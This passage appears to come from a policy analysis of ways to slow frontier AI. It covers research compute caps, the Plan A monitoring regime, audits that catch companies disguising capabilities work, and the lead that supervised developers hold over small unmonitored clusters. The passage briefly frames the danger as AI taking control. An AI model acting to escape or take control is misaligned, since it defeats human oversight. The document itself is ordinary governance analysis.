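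In one illustration, a company starts by using 66% of its compute for capabilities, including some customer use that feeds back into training. After the change, that share falls to 20%, and the share going to customers rises from 19% to 51%.

The research model from the earlier discussion of labour and compute gives a rough idea of the effect. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute 4.4-fold. If labour stays the same, progress falls to about half its former speed, and *g* falls from 3 to about 1.8. The true slowdown might be greater, since the cap also counts the compute used by AI systems that do research. If AI did all the research and its output rose in proportion to compute, progress would fall to less than a quarter of its former speed.

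The effect wears off if a company keeps buying chips. The world's stock of AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a company's compute grew at that rate, 15% of it would equal the company's original research budget after about a year and a half. To sustain the delay, regulators would have to lower the percentage or cap the absolute amount of research compute.

One option that Lifland and colleagues describe instead sets minimum shares of compute for other uses, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. Competitors could then use any improvement in capabilities, so companies would have much less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research. Officials would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums if progress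 remained too fast.

Auditors would still have a difficult job. Dean and Larsen list misclassified research and the use of outside computers among the most worrying ways to cheat. Under their plan, each company would describe perhaps 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of that compute secretly went to capabilities work, the chance of choosing at least one such project would be 96%, but if only 2% did, it would be 45%. Auditors would also have to recognise the deception from the project's description.

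Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every other way of slowing AI also needs verified accounts of how compute is allocated. Without them, a company could obey a limit on training runs, a loss limit or a waiting period in its declared data centres and break it on hidden chips. Verified accounts would let governments slow research as well as delay training runs, so unused methods would not pile up as they would under a loss limit.

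Dean and Larsen think their cap most likely won't be enough to prevent AI from taking control. They want governments to use the extra year to adopt something more durable, either Plan A or MIRI's treaty, which they call Plan S.

### Plan A

Lifland and colleagues describe Plan A as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to slow frontier AI development, within a broader set of policies. Research into better methods would continue. According to backslashN, developers would share algorithmic progress publicly, on the premise that this is safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of it. Supervised developers would have to move fast enough to stay ahead of what smaller, unmonitored clusters could do.

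The size of their lead depends on compute. Suppose everyone uses the same published methods and an unmonitored cluster has 16 H100s, as in MIRI's draft, so it can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. The table gives the time until the cluster can match a supervised model trained today.

| Compute for the supervised model | Lead at *g* = 3 | Lead at *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
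| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.7 years | 1 year |

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP therefore matters a great deal to Plan A. On 5 December, backslashN worried that unmonitored chips might soon become dangerous, or might already be. Another commenter thought secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so the world could not hold AI back for as long. The commenter's reasons were that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that better algorithms seem easier to find.

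Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. In his example, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since then are worth a threefold increase in compute, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it today, and more to match Fable 5.2. He guesses that a larger model, whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

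A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs more than 11,000 H100s, which inspectors could probably find. If Nesov is right, a small cluster is still years away from matching Fable. But his figures are guesses, and he leaves open how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

Kaplan's forecast is a bigger problem for Plan A than the disclosure. He thinks that as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if its research were not limited. Supervised developers would then stop increasing their lead in training compute. He also says compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Under Plan A, companies would publish the methods from those experiments, and a secret project could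 use them without running the experiments itself.

Publishing all important methods would help inspectors because governments could calculate what a hidden cluster might achieve, rather than being surprised by a company's secret discovery. A secret discovery elsewhere could still surprise them.

### Small developers outside the rules

The table compares the five designs.

| Design | What it measures | What efficiency gains do to it | What it must police | Burden from small developers |
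|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss limit | Prediction error after pre-training | The limit stays put and permitted compute falls automatically | Training methods, data and hidden runs | Grows at the full rate |
| Capability threshold | Abilities of a trained model | The limit stays put, but more developers can reach it | Tests of released and internal models, and hidden runs | Grows at the full rate |
| Large-developer rules | Revenue or spending | Exempt companies can train stronger models | A short list of companies | Avoided by leaving them out |
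| Research compute cap | Share of a company's chips | Progress continues, but more slowly | All the company's computing, including hidden chips | Postponed |
| Plan A | Progress of supervised and unsupervised developers | Unsupervised chips eventually become dangerous | Every cluster above the unsupervised size | Postponed while the lead lasts |

Rules for large developers avoid the growing enforcement burden only because they don't cover the smaller developers who create it. A cap on research compute has the same gap, since nobody audits companies that aren't covered, but it can still affect small developers indirectly because many of them copy models and methods from the leaders. Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal.

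Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At *g* = 3, an unsupervised cluster of 16 H100s could train one 4.8 years from now. If a cap on the large companies lowered *g* to 1.8 everywhere, the cluster could not do so for about nine years, and governments would have almost twice as long before they had to search for clusters that small.

That case is optimistic because it assumes that regulators tighten the cap as companies buy chips, that foreign developers slow down too, and that small groups discover little on their own. A loss limit would not bring the same delay unless governments also restricted research into better methods. Companies would keep improving their methods while the limit held, and a single leak could give an unaudited developer several years of progress.
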